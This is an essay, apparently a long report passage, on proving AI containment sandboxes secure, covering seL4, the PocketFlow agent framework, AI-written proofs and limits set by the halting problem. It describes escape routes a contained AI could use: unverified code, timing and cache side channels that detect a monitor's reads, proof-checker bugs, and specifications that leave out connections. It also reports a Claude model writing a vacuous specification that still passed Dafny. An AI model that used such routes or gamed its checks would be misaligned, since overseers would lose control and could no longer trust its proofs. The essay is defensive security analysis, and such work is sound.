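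The rule holds at the start because *L* is empty. Each row shows that if the rule holds before an action, it also holds afterwards. The rule is therefore an invariant, which means no sequence of actions can break it. Testing every sequence of just 30 actions, at a million sequences a second, would take more than 36,000 years, because there are 4<sup>30</sup>, or over 10<sup>18</sup>, of them even if we ignore what the messages contain.

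The proof makes no assumption about the AI's intelligence or aims. The AI may submit any message at any time, so within the model a superintelligent system has no more options than one that acts at random. This is the main attraction of using a proof to contain an AI whose abilities are still unknown.

Trying to prove a container secure can also expose a flaw. Suppose the designers number the messages and let the AI correct one after submitting it. The gateway approves message 7, the AI changes it, and the gateway sends the changed version, which it never approved. Testers might never try the actions in that order, but the proof has to cover corrections, so the table needs a fifth row, and the argument fails there. The designers could fix this by making approved messages impossible to change.

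*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) carries out a proof of this kind for real software, a small framework called PocketFlow that turns a language model's decisions into actions. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with nothing inside it, which may return any action of the permitted type. It shows that a model of PocketFlow reads files only in an assigned folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

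PocketFlow's interface had only four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney point out that if an interface offers a general tool for running commands, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that tool. An agent that repairs software usually needs such a tool. For that agent, a proof about the framework would establish little, and the company would need a proof about the virtual machine underneath.

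### What the toy theorem leaves out

The theorem about the toy container is true, but a real container built to the same design could still fail in many ways:

- The AI might have other actions. In the model it can only submit messages, but a flaw in the hypervisor could let a real agent write to the network directly.
- The gateway might approve the wrong things. A gateway that approves every message satisfies the theorem, as does one that never sends anything.
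- The model has no clock, so the theorem does not rule out covert channels, such as the timing of approved messages.
- Somebody might have left a second connection open, or might carry a disk out of the building.
- The sets in the model can grow without limit, while a real gateway has a fixed amount of memory and may misbehave when it is full.
- Whoever reads an approved message might do something harmful because of it.

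The failures of 2026 were largely of these kinds, from the zero-days in OpenAI's package server to the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

Moon and Varshney identify three possible causes of failure in a verified container. The proof may not go through, some effect may bypass the interface in the model, or the policy may omit something that people wanted. Dafny detects only the first, by rejecting the proof. It can accept a proof even when either of the other two problems is present.

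### A proof about one line of code

Proofs about program code often concern small details that designs leave out. For example, many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which can represent only the numbers from 0 to 2<sup>32</sup> − 1. A larger result wraps around to the beginning, like a car's mileage counter.

Suppose a program needs memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each, so it calculates 16*n*. If *n* is 2<sup>28</sup>, the answer should be 2<sup>32</sup>, but in 32-bit arithmetic it wraps around to 0. The program then reserves too little memory and may write the items over other data. In a sandbox, that could give an agent control of something it should not be able to access.

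If the program first rejects any count above 2<sup>28</sup> − 1, or 268,435,455, this cannot happen, because

16*n* ≤ 16 × (2<sup>28</sup> − 1) = 2<sup>32</sup> − 16 < 2<sup>32</sup>.

*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) promotes Blain's own verification tool with an example in which one line of arithmetic covers all 268 million permitted cases. An automatic solver searched for a permitted count that would overflow and showed that none exists. Blain acknowledges that such examples are simplified patterns and not models of whole programs.

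If the next line of the program adds 24 bytes for a header, the largest permitted count gives 2<sup>32</sup> + 8, which wraps around to 8. The program then reserves 8 bytes instead of 4 billion, even though the proof about the multiplication is still correct.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a similar case in a real program, lean-zip. Ten AI agents wrote this file-compression software, along with proofs in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked mathematics. One main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The blogger had Claude attack the software with over 105 million automated tests, which found no memory errors in the code the proofs covered.

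The tests did find two bugs elsewhere. One could crash the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, where adding a 24-byte header to a very large size could overflow. By itself, the theorem about compression covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

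### From the policy to the machine code

The toy proof is about sets of messages, but a processor runs machine code. Refinement is the method for connecting them. A detailed description of a system refines a simpler one if everything the detailed version can do is something the simpler version allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, who proved an information-flow property of the seL4 kernel, write this as

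execution(*C*, *s*, *as*) ⊆ execution(*A*, *s*, *as*), for every *s* and *as*.

*A* is the simpler description and *C* the more detailed one. Each side is the set of states the system can reach from the starting state *s* through the sequence of steps *as*.

A full proof for the toy gateway would have three steps. The first shows that the design obeys the policy, as the table did. The second shows that the source code, which programmers write, refines the design. The third shows that the machine code refines the source code. If all three hold, the machine code obeys the policy too.

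Suppose the design allows any number of approved messages, but the program has room for only 1,000. The second link has to cover what happens with the 1,001st. If the program does not approve it, the refinement still holds, because the design does not require the gateway to approve any message. If the program writes the message over neighbouring data, the proof fails, because the design does not allow that.

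Any link that isn't proved has to be assumed. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that their property holds for seL4's source code, but assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, worked correctly.

Refinement preserves rules such as *L* ⊆ *A*, because if the design never reaches a forbidden state, a program that does only what the design allows never reaches one either. But refinement may not preserve secrecy. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* warns that step-by-step development tends not to preserve security properties. Suppose a design lets the gateway answer each request with any digit from 0 to 9. An observer learns nothing about a secret key from the design, because every digit is possible whatever the key is. A program that always answers with a digit of the key is a valid refinement, because it does only what the design allows, but it reveals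 the key.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a version of noninterference that refinement does preserve. They could then prove it for a relatively simple specification of seL4 and carry the result over to the source code. They estimate that this reduced the effort about tenfold.

### What "proved secure" leaves unsaid

When specialists say a system has been "proved secure", they mean that a model of it withstands an attacker with particular powers. Other people tend to think the system itself withstands every attack. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website explained why its proofs don't guarantee this. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which may not cover the disaster that happens.

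A proof that a container is secure applies to a model of the computer, so it shows that the real container is secure only if the model matches the computer in the ways that matter to the proof. For example, row-hammer attacks can change a memory cell without writing to it. If a proof assumes that only writing to a cell can change it, the proof still holds for the model, but the model doesn't accurately describe a computer vulnerable to this attack.

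Murray and van Oorschot divide the assumptions into three groups. Some concern the environment, and operators can make them true by configuring the system properly. Others concern the attacker's powers, which designers may be tempted to understate because a weaker attacker makes the proof easier. The rest concern things like the hardware, which the designers can't control.

An assumption can also be hidden in the model. When seL4's developers proved their result about information flow, they cautioned that it might miss a channel through some part of a processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, a colleague found such a channel on the type of processor they had used for the proof. The model did not include that part of the processor, so checking the proof could not have revealed the leak.

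Proving a system secure can also require changing it. The seL4 result requires operators to turn off most interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor. Murray and van Oorschot call this a severe restriction for many uses. Researchers also added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for secure connections, to make it easier to analyse. It is unclear whether the added message stops a real attack or only helps the proof. A company that changes its container for the sake of a proof should ask which attacks each change prevents.

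A proof is still useful. Once a checker has accepted a proof about some code, reviewers no longer have to search that code for violations of the proven property. They can concentrate on whether the assumptions are true, which is a much smaller job but requires different expertise.

The proof checker is also part of the trusted computing base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a bug in Lean let the company produce a bogus proof of the theorem. The trick worked only if the user trusted compiled code as well as Lean's small core for checking proofs, and Lean listed this as an extra assumption. Openwall (2026) published a notice about a bug in the core itself. In July 2026, someone posted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and both Lean and an independent checker accepted it. Finding the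 cause took three days. Such bugs are rare and probably matter little for most proofs, but they matter more if whoever wrote the proof is trying to deceive its readers.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, assumes that an agent may add an unproved step or weaken a specification until it is trivial. A checker can reject many unproved steps, but people have to review and test the specification, because they cannot prove that it expresses what they want.

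Moon and Varshney found a version of this problem when they had Claude models write specifications. In one experiment, a model that could see the program's code left blank the field that a safety rule referred to, so the rule was true only because there was nothing to check. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three tests they had designed to catch bad specifications.

### A short argument with few assumptions

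Yudkowsky's dialogues set an informal standard that is in some ways close to formal proof. Coral, an expert in the dialogues, distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one, from a deeper "security mindset", a term Yudkowsky takes from Schneier. Someone with this mindset wants a simple argument that the system is safe, and tries to make that argument rely on fewer assumptions.

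Coral's example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia may encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere. The system can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places helps little, because a flaw that exposes one may expose them all. It is better to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the system can check a new entry against but cannot feasibly turn back into the password. The system's security then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

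Coral also advises stating assumptions as neutral facts. The dialogue replaces the hope that nobody can guess the password with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. If each password is chosen at random from 2<sup>50</sup> equally likely ones, a trillion guesses have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a particular password. The second claim can be broken down into limits on connections, guessing speed and time. An attacker who makes one guess a second on each of 300,000 connections for 30 days makes about 780 billion guesses.

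The company could treat its container the same way. It would restate "The agent cannot reach the internet" as a list of the virtual machine's connections, the machines at the other end, and the functions each of those machines offers. A person can check every item. If Anthropic and Irregular had done this for their tests, they would probably have noticed the open connection.

This standard is in some tension with the layered prototype that Babcock and colleagues proposed. Coral accepts backup defences but wants a main defence that people expect to hold by itself, and warns that extra layers can make a system harder to understand. In the second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral adds that developers cannot add security to a finished product. OpenBSD, a security-first operating system, does far less than the popular system Ubuntu because its developers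 could not review as much code or track as many assumptions as Ubuntu contains.

The dialogues are fiction and offer little evidence. Coral's claim that people without the security mindset always fail at securing complex systems is much too strong to rest on a few examples. An informal argument can also contain a mistake that nobody notices, which a proof checker would probably have caught. But no checker can examine whether a formal proof's assumptions are true, so it is still useful to ask, as Coral does, whether people really believe them.

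The two standards also differ in what has to be short. A formal proof can run to millions of lines because a computer checks it, but people still have to read the theorem, the model and the assumptions, which can also be long. Murray and van Oorschot cite a proof about isolation on one family of processors in which the model alone is about 7,000 lines. They also report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, spent about a week understanding seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to teach it. Managers deciding whether to run an AI in a verified container will usually have less time and training than he did.

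## How far do proofs about real systems reach?

The seL4 kernel is probably the most thoroughly verified software on which a developer could build a container. It is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the code that needs full control of the hardware. File systems, networking and device drivers run as ordinary programs outside it. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. It can act as a hypervisor, so the company with the software-repairing agent could run the agent's virtual machine on it.

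### What the seL4 proofs establish

The central proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C source code does only what its specification allows. This rules out many common flaws, such as crashes and writes past the end of an array. The original team finished the proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

Heiser reports that this proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and that it used 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that traditional engineering of highly secure software costs as much without guaranteeing anything, but accepts that only software with many uses can justify the effort.

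Correct code can still implement a bad specification, so the team proved that the specification enforces three security properties. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes them. Integrity means a program cannot change data without authorisation, confidentiality means it cannot learn information without authorisation, and availability means it cannot interfere with another program's access to resources. These results also apply to the C code, because the code refines the specification.

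seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that programs cannot forge. Each capability identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and what the holder may do with it. A program without a capability for a channel cannot use that channel, however clever its code is. But the operators decide which capabilities each program gets, and the security proofs apply only if they set the system up as the theorems require. For some configurations, a verified program does this setup from a written description.

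The last step is from source code to machine code. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably contains bugs. The team used automated tools to prove that the machine code the compiler produced for seL4 does what the C code should do, rather than trying to verify the compiler itself.

Each seL4 proof applies only to particular processors. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created seL4, lists machine-code proofs for only two processor types.

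| What the proof covers | 32-bit Arm | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit RISC-V | 64-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code matches the specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Machine code matches the C code | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Most servers use x86 or 64-bit Arm processors. A company running seL4 on 64-bit Arm would have to trust the compiler, and on x86 it would have no proof that seL4 keeps programs apart.

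### Where the bugs have been

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since 2009, or an integrity defect since the team completed the integrity proof. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover. By contrast, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and knew of patches for 629.

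The contrast exaggerates the benefit of proof, because seL4 is tiny and attracts far fewer attackers than the most popular open-source software. The defects in seL4's unverified code are better evidence of that benefit. Mostly the same people wrote and tested that code, and they found faults in it, so the clean record of the verified code is probably not due to a lack of scrutiny.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes three security flaws that its developers fixed in July:

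- A program with enough control over memory could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. The flaw broke availability and had been in every earlier version. It was in code for managing the processor's cache, which the proofs assume is correct.
- On some Arm configurations, again including verified ones, one guest operating system could overwrite a value belonging to another. This was a limited breach of integrity. The proofs assume that the kernel correctly saves and restores such values when it switches between programs.
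- Code in a virtual machine could escape and take control of the kernel. This affected only unverified x86 configurations, and the escape needed help from the program outside the virtual machine that manages it.

The next release, 17.0.0, mainly addressed problems in unverified configurations and in code the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of these problems. An AI trying to escape would also do best to concentrate on those parts of the system.

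### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the theorems apply:

- About 340 lines of Arm assembly code, which programmers wrote by hand mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. Other processors need a similar amount.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a proper starting state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
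- Devices that can access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave.
- For confidentiality, the model of the hardware includes every channel that can carry information. The foundation says it knows this is false, so the theorem covers only the channels in the model.

Address translation leaves another, less visible gap. The kernel relies on the processor to translate the addresses it uses into memory locations, and the developers had to list the conditions under which this is safe. They proved that the kernel meets those conditions, but no checker can confirm that the list is complete.

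Direct memory access matters most for an AI container. It lets a device, such as a network card, read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or hostile device could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation says that developers must verify the drivers for such devices for the proof to hold. Many computers have an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. In the foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Heiser lists a clean model for supporting IOMMUs as work in progress.

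### Timing and multiple cores

The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes UNSW's proposed remedy, time protection. The kernel gives each program its own section of the large caches. It cannot divide the small caches inside a processor core, so it empties them whenever it switches programs. It then waits until a fixed moment before starting the next program, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing.

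The x86 and Arm processors in earlier tests lacked instructions for clearing some of this hidden state, so some channels could not be closed. Researchers at UNSW and ETH Zürich have since worked with an experimental RISC-V processor that has the missing features. In September 2026 the UNSW team was still working on the proof. Even a complete proof would apply only to hardware with those features, which most servers lack.

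It is hard to stop one-way communication from leaking information back to the sender. Suppose an agent writes a log into shared memory and a monitor reads it. The monitor sends nothing back, but reading the log changes what is in the cache. The agent can time its next access to the log and may learn that somebody has read it. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, shows that preventing this requires hardware that can empty a chosen section of the cache.

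The proofs also cover only a single processor core, while a server may have a hundred or more. They assume that nothing else changes the kernel's data while it runs, which is no longer true when several cores share a kernel. One solution is a lock that lets only one core run the kernel at a time, but at the 2026 summit Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reported that this can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. Another is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which avoids the lock and should let the team reuse more of the existing proof. This design is now being verified.

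Proofs about seL4 are advancing slowly but steadily. In June 2026, after years of work, Proofcraft proved that the C code of seL4's real-time version is correct on RISC-V, and it is now adapting the proof for 64-bit Arm. The work uncovered some of the problems that developers fixed in July. Even for standard seL4, Sison points out that nobody has proved everything a programmer would expect from reading the manual. For example, anyone verifying a program that waits for a message has to assume that the kernel's specification matches the manual's description of the wait. In July, the UNSW team had almost finished proofs for some of these cases.

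### Verified hypervisors

In an seL4 system, each virtual machine has its own monitor, the program that simulates its devices. The monitor runs outside the kernel, with only the capabilities it needs. QEMU was the monitor in Dinaburg's tests. Flaws like those his agent found in QEMU would give the agent control of an seL4 monitor, but to reach other parts of the system it would still have to get past the kernel or use a connection the monitor held.

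The flaw in seL4's unverified x86 version allowed an escape only if a virtual machine and its monitor cooperated. An agent that had taken over its monitor would control both, which is why the remaining barrier matters. On 64-bit Arm, the security proofs now cover the virtual processors that seL4 provides to guest operating systems.

Neutrality, a member of the seL4 Foundation, is building a cloud platform called Atoll on seL4. The company promises a mathematical proof that customers' workloads are isolated from each other.

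KVM is the hypervisor in Linux. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li, Gu and colleagues at Columbia University moved the KVM functions that protect virtual machines into a small core and treated the rest of KVM as untrusted. They proved that the core protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, including on computers with several processors. This lets developers keep most of a large existing hypervisor without verifying it.

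The Columbia proof suits a cloud customer who worries about the host and other customers. It is less suited to containment because the untrusted part includes the host's Linux system. An agent that took over that part might be unable to read other virtual machines' data but could still use the host's network connection.

### A proof about an agent framework

The PocketFlow proof of May 2026 is about a framework, the software that carries out a model's requests. At each step, the model chooses an action *a*. The framework, in state *s*, responds with an event *e*, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state *s*′. Moon and Varshney write the policy as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) and prove that it holds at every step, for every possible sequence of actions. If the framework refuses a request, the event has no outside effect, so the theorem limits what the framework does as well as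 what it records.

This theorem, like the one about the toy container, holds no matter how capable the model is. Moon and Varshney contrast this with training and monitoring, which rely on assumptions about how the model behaves.

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot bypass the verified interface, for example through a flaw in Python or the operating system. Users also have to trust the Dafny compiler, which generated the working Python program from the verified code, and the code that turns the model's text into one of the permitted actions. Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox for these reasons.

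Such a framework could run in a virtual machine on seL4. The framework would limit what the agent could request in normal operation, and the kernel would limit the damage if the agent took over the framework. The protection would then depend on the virtual machine's connections, which neither proof covers.

### What a container for a frontier model would add

A sandbox for the commands an agent runs is much easier to verify than the machines that run the model. The software-repairing agent's virtual machine needs a processor, memory, storage and a connection to the package server. The model can run elsewhere and exchange text with the virtual machine. Developers could plausibly build such a sandbox on seL4 now, but they would have to accept the assumptions behind seL4's proofs and replace or isolate the package server.

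They would need much more if the agent did AI research, which requires accelerators, or if they wanted to contain the machines that hold the model's weights:

- Accelerators, the processors that do most of a model's calculations, use direct memory access, so they are among the devices that seL4's proofs assume are absent or harmless.
- Each accelerator needs a driver, usually a large and complicated one.
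- Accelerators, network cards and storage devices contain firmware, which is built-in software that may survive when an operator wipes the machine.
- A large model runs on many machines at once, connected by fast networks, while an seL4 proof covers the kernel on one machine.
- Cluster-management software starts jobs and holds powerful credentials, so a flaw in it could undo the isolation on every machine.

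Drivers can be simpler than they usually are. For LionsOS, an operating system that the UNSW group is building on seL4, a second-year student wrote a network device driver in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. But proving a driver correct requires an accurate description of the device, and Liam Murphy of UNSW warned at the 2026 summit that manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy's team derives its descriptions from the circuit designs, which it can do because its chip is open source. Makers of commercial accelerators generally keep their designs secret, so outsiders could not do the same.

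Developers could avoid much of this work by treating the accelerator as part of the adversary. LionsOS can already run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, with an IOMMU to restrict the device. Developers could likewise put the model, the accelerator, its driver and its firmware inside the container's boundary, and prove only that nothing gets out. If accelerators in several machines connect directly, the boundary would have to enclose the whole group.

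This design leaves far less to verify, but its security depends heavily on the IOMMU and the group's outside connections. It also makes resetting the system harder, because an AI that changed the firmware could leave something behind for the next run. The driver could still damage the AI's own work, but a container does not need to prevent that.

### How the effort grows

Heiser writes that verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If we use lines of code as a rough substitute for the size of the specification, and start from seL4's 11 person-years, then verifying *n* lines in one piece would take

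11 × (*n* / 8,500)<sup>2</sup> person-years.

For 100,000 lines, this gives about 1,500 person-years. For an operating system of 20 million lines, it gives about 61 million.

Splitting the system into modules greatly reduces the effort of verifying it. If verifying *n* lines in one piece takes *n*<sup>2</sup> units of effort, then verifying them as *k* equal modules takes *k* × (*n*/*k*)<sup>2</sup> = *n*<sup>2</sup>/*k*. The table shows the estimate in person-years for one piece, for modules the size of seL4, and for modules of 500 lines. Most components in a typical LionsOS system are shorter than 500 lines.

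| Lines of code | One piece | Modules of 8,500 lines | Modules of 500 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 11 | 11 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 130 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 1,300 | 76 |

The right-hand column is much too optimistic. Its top row implies that the seL4 team could have finished in under eight months, but Heiser explains that a minimal kernel has little internal modularity because its functions depend on each other. Dividing a system also creates interfaces, which need their own specifications.

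Someone also has to prove that the modules work together. *Mechanising LRG* (Zhao, 2026) describes a method for components that run at the same time on seL4. Each component's proof states what the component relies on the others to do and what it guarantees in return. A further proof has to show that each component's guarantees cover what the others rely on it to do, and that all the guarantees together ensure the property the designers want.

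Even so, the middle column suggests that the size of a container matters less than whether its designers can divide it into parts. At 130 person-years, a proof for 100,000 lines would be a large project, but a company that trains frontier models could afford it. A proof for a million lines, at 1,300 person-years, would be a very large project. Neither figure includes the work of finding enough people with the right skills or repeating parts of the proof when the software changes.

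### Proofs written by AI

These estimates assume that people write the proofs. In 2026, AI agents wrote some of the largest computer-checked proofs ever made. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In both cases, the agents had existing human proofs to work from.

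Agents have also written proofs about widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the result is 900 times as long as seL4's first proof. The number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty, but no human team could have written so many.

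Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These proofs show that the machine code has several of the protocol's security properties, such as authentication and the secrecy of the initial key exchange. The result applies to Signal's existing code, whereas the seL4 developers kept their kernel small so they could verify it.

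AI models and human experts at the security company Zellic worked together on a proof about an entire program running on Linux. According to Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, the proof covers the x86 machine code, including the standard C library. Because the proof is about machine code, it doesn't require trusting a compiler. This approach could also help with x86 servers, for which seL4 has no machine-code proof.

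Libraries and single programs are easier to verify than a kernel or hypervisor, which manages the hardware itself, must handle interruptions at any moment, and on a modern server has to coordinate many cores. The results for libraries therefore do not show that agents could soon verify a container for a frontier model, but they do make seL4's original cost a poor guide to the cost of such a project today.

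If AI made proofs take 100 times less effort, 11 person-years could cover 85,000 lines verified as one piece. That is only ten times as many as before, because the effort grows with the square of the size. If the code were split into modules of 8,500 lines, the same effort could cover 850,000. It would also become practical to verify a container again after each update. Modular designs would still help, but designers would no longer have to keep the system as small as seL4.

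### Why people can trust a proof from an untrusted AI

We could use an AI to prove that a container for AI is secure without trusting it, because a formal proof can be checked regardless of who wrote it. The proof is a series of steps, and a checker tests whether each follows from the rules of logic. Similarly, anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without trusting the person who found the factors.

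The checker can be much smaller than the software that searches for proofs. The seL4 team uses Isabelle, whose developers designed it so that users must trust only a small part of it. A separate program can also check the finished proof. In DeepMind's project, the agents' proofs counted only if Lean's core accepted them as proofs of the approved specification.

Proof checkers can have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed. An AI that wanted its container to fail could look for such a bug instead of a valid proof. Developers can make this harder by using several independent checkers and running them on machines the AI cannot reach. But the seL4 Foundation advises people who worry about its proofs to worry about the assumptions instead, because the assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

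A proof checker cannot verify that a specification expresses what people want, so people have to read the specification themselves. This is a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose one-line statement mathematicians have understood for centuries. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker saves people from reading the proofs, which run to 250 lines for each of those lines. But one careful reader, at 100 lines an hour, would still need about 260 hours to read the specifications and descriptions, and a mistake in them could make a correct proof misleading.

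Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less work, the main difficulty becomes writing specifications and models and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this kind of expertise, but the seL4 and PocketFlow proofs support their view. The flaws that reached verified seL4 configurations were in parts the developers had assumed to be correct, and one of the AI-written PocketFlow specifications left a safety rule with nothing to check.

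AI can also help with specifications by drafting them, looking for missing cases, and searching for harmful behaviour they would permit. DeepMind's agents wrote specifications under human guidance. But the people responsible for a container should not let the AI they want to contain decide what "secure" means. If that AI left a network connection out of the model of the system, the checker would still accept the proof.

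## Does mathematics rule out a proof of containment?

Several papers argue that a proof of containment is impossible in principle, in which case better tools would not help. The best known, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), bases this claim on limits to what any computer can compute. Its theorem is correct, but it concerns a procedure that predicts whether other programs will do harm, and a container can work without making that prediction.

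### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually halt, while others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input.

Suppose someone had such a checker. A programmer could use it to write a program, *G*, that takes the text of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If the checker predicts that the program would halt, *G* runs forever. Otherwise, *G* halts. When *G* is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about *G* whichever answer it gives, so no checker can always be right.

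A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly, in a finite time, for every program. People can still answer an undecidable question for many particular programs. For example, whether a program halts is undecidable, but a program that only prints one line clearly halts.

Proving safety is much harder for other programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 18th century. They have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Running the program for longer could reveal that it is unsafe but could never prove that it is safe.

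Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof. Suppose that a program *q* has the property and that a program which runs forever without answering lacks it. For any program *M* and input *w*, one can build a new program that first runs *M* on *w* and then behaves exactly like *q*. The new program has the property if *M* halts on *w* and lacks it otherwise. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.

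The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A simple search can show whether a program contains a particular instruction, even though no checker can always determine whether the program will ever carry it out.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. Let *R* be the program an AI runs and *D* its input, which may describe the state of the world. The harming problem is to compute Harm(*R*, *D*), which is true if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and false otherwise.
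2. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the program if Harm is true and allows it to run if Harm is false.
3. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a program called HaltHarm that runs *T* on *I* without affecting the outside world and then, if *T* ever finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*. Anyone who could always compute Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, so nobody can.

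Alfonseca and colleagues connect arbitrary programs with a superintelligent AI by assuming that the AI could simulate any program on any input, and that at least one action available to it harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The theorem shows that no computable procedure can always reach an answer, block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Its definition of containment includes the last condition. A procedure that blocks everything meets the first two conditions and fails only the third, because it also blocks harmless programs. The theorem therefore does not rule out perfect safety with some loss of usefulness.

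The paper makes a weaker claim than its title. It notes that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are, for practical purposes, confident of avoiding the troublesome cases. It suggests that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful must accept some error rate, however small. But a judge that rejects every doubtful case can limit its errors to rejecting harmless machines.

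### Proving something about one container

Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable.

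Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligent AI would be too general for it. CSER answers that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That may be possible for some systems, but an agent that repairs software has to run whatever code it is repairing.

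A better answer is to leave the AI unrestricted and prove something only about the container. The proof about the toy container allowed the AI to submit any message at any time, so it holds even for an AI that can run any possible program. The seL4 kernel shows that this approach can work for real software. No general procedure can predict what the programs running on seL4 will do, but the proofs establish limits on what those programs can reach.

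Suppose, for example, that HaltHarm runs in a container with no connection through which it could carry out the harmful action. We may never learn whether *T* halts, but the answer no longer matters, because the harmful action would have no effect outside the container.

This approach works for rules about the boundary, such as which machines the AI can contact. It does not determine whether a permitted message will lead somebody to do harm, so the objection still applies to any proof that no human will ever come to harm because of an AI.

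Another possible reply is that Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so in principle someone could check every case. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

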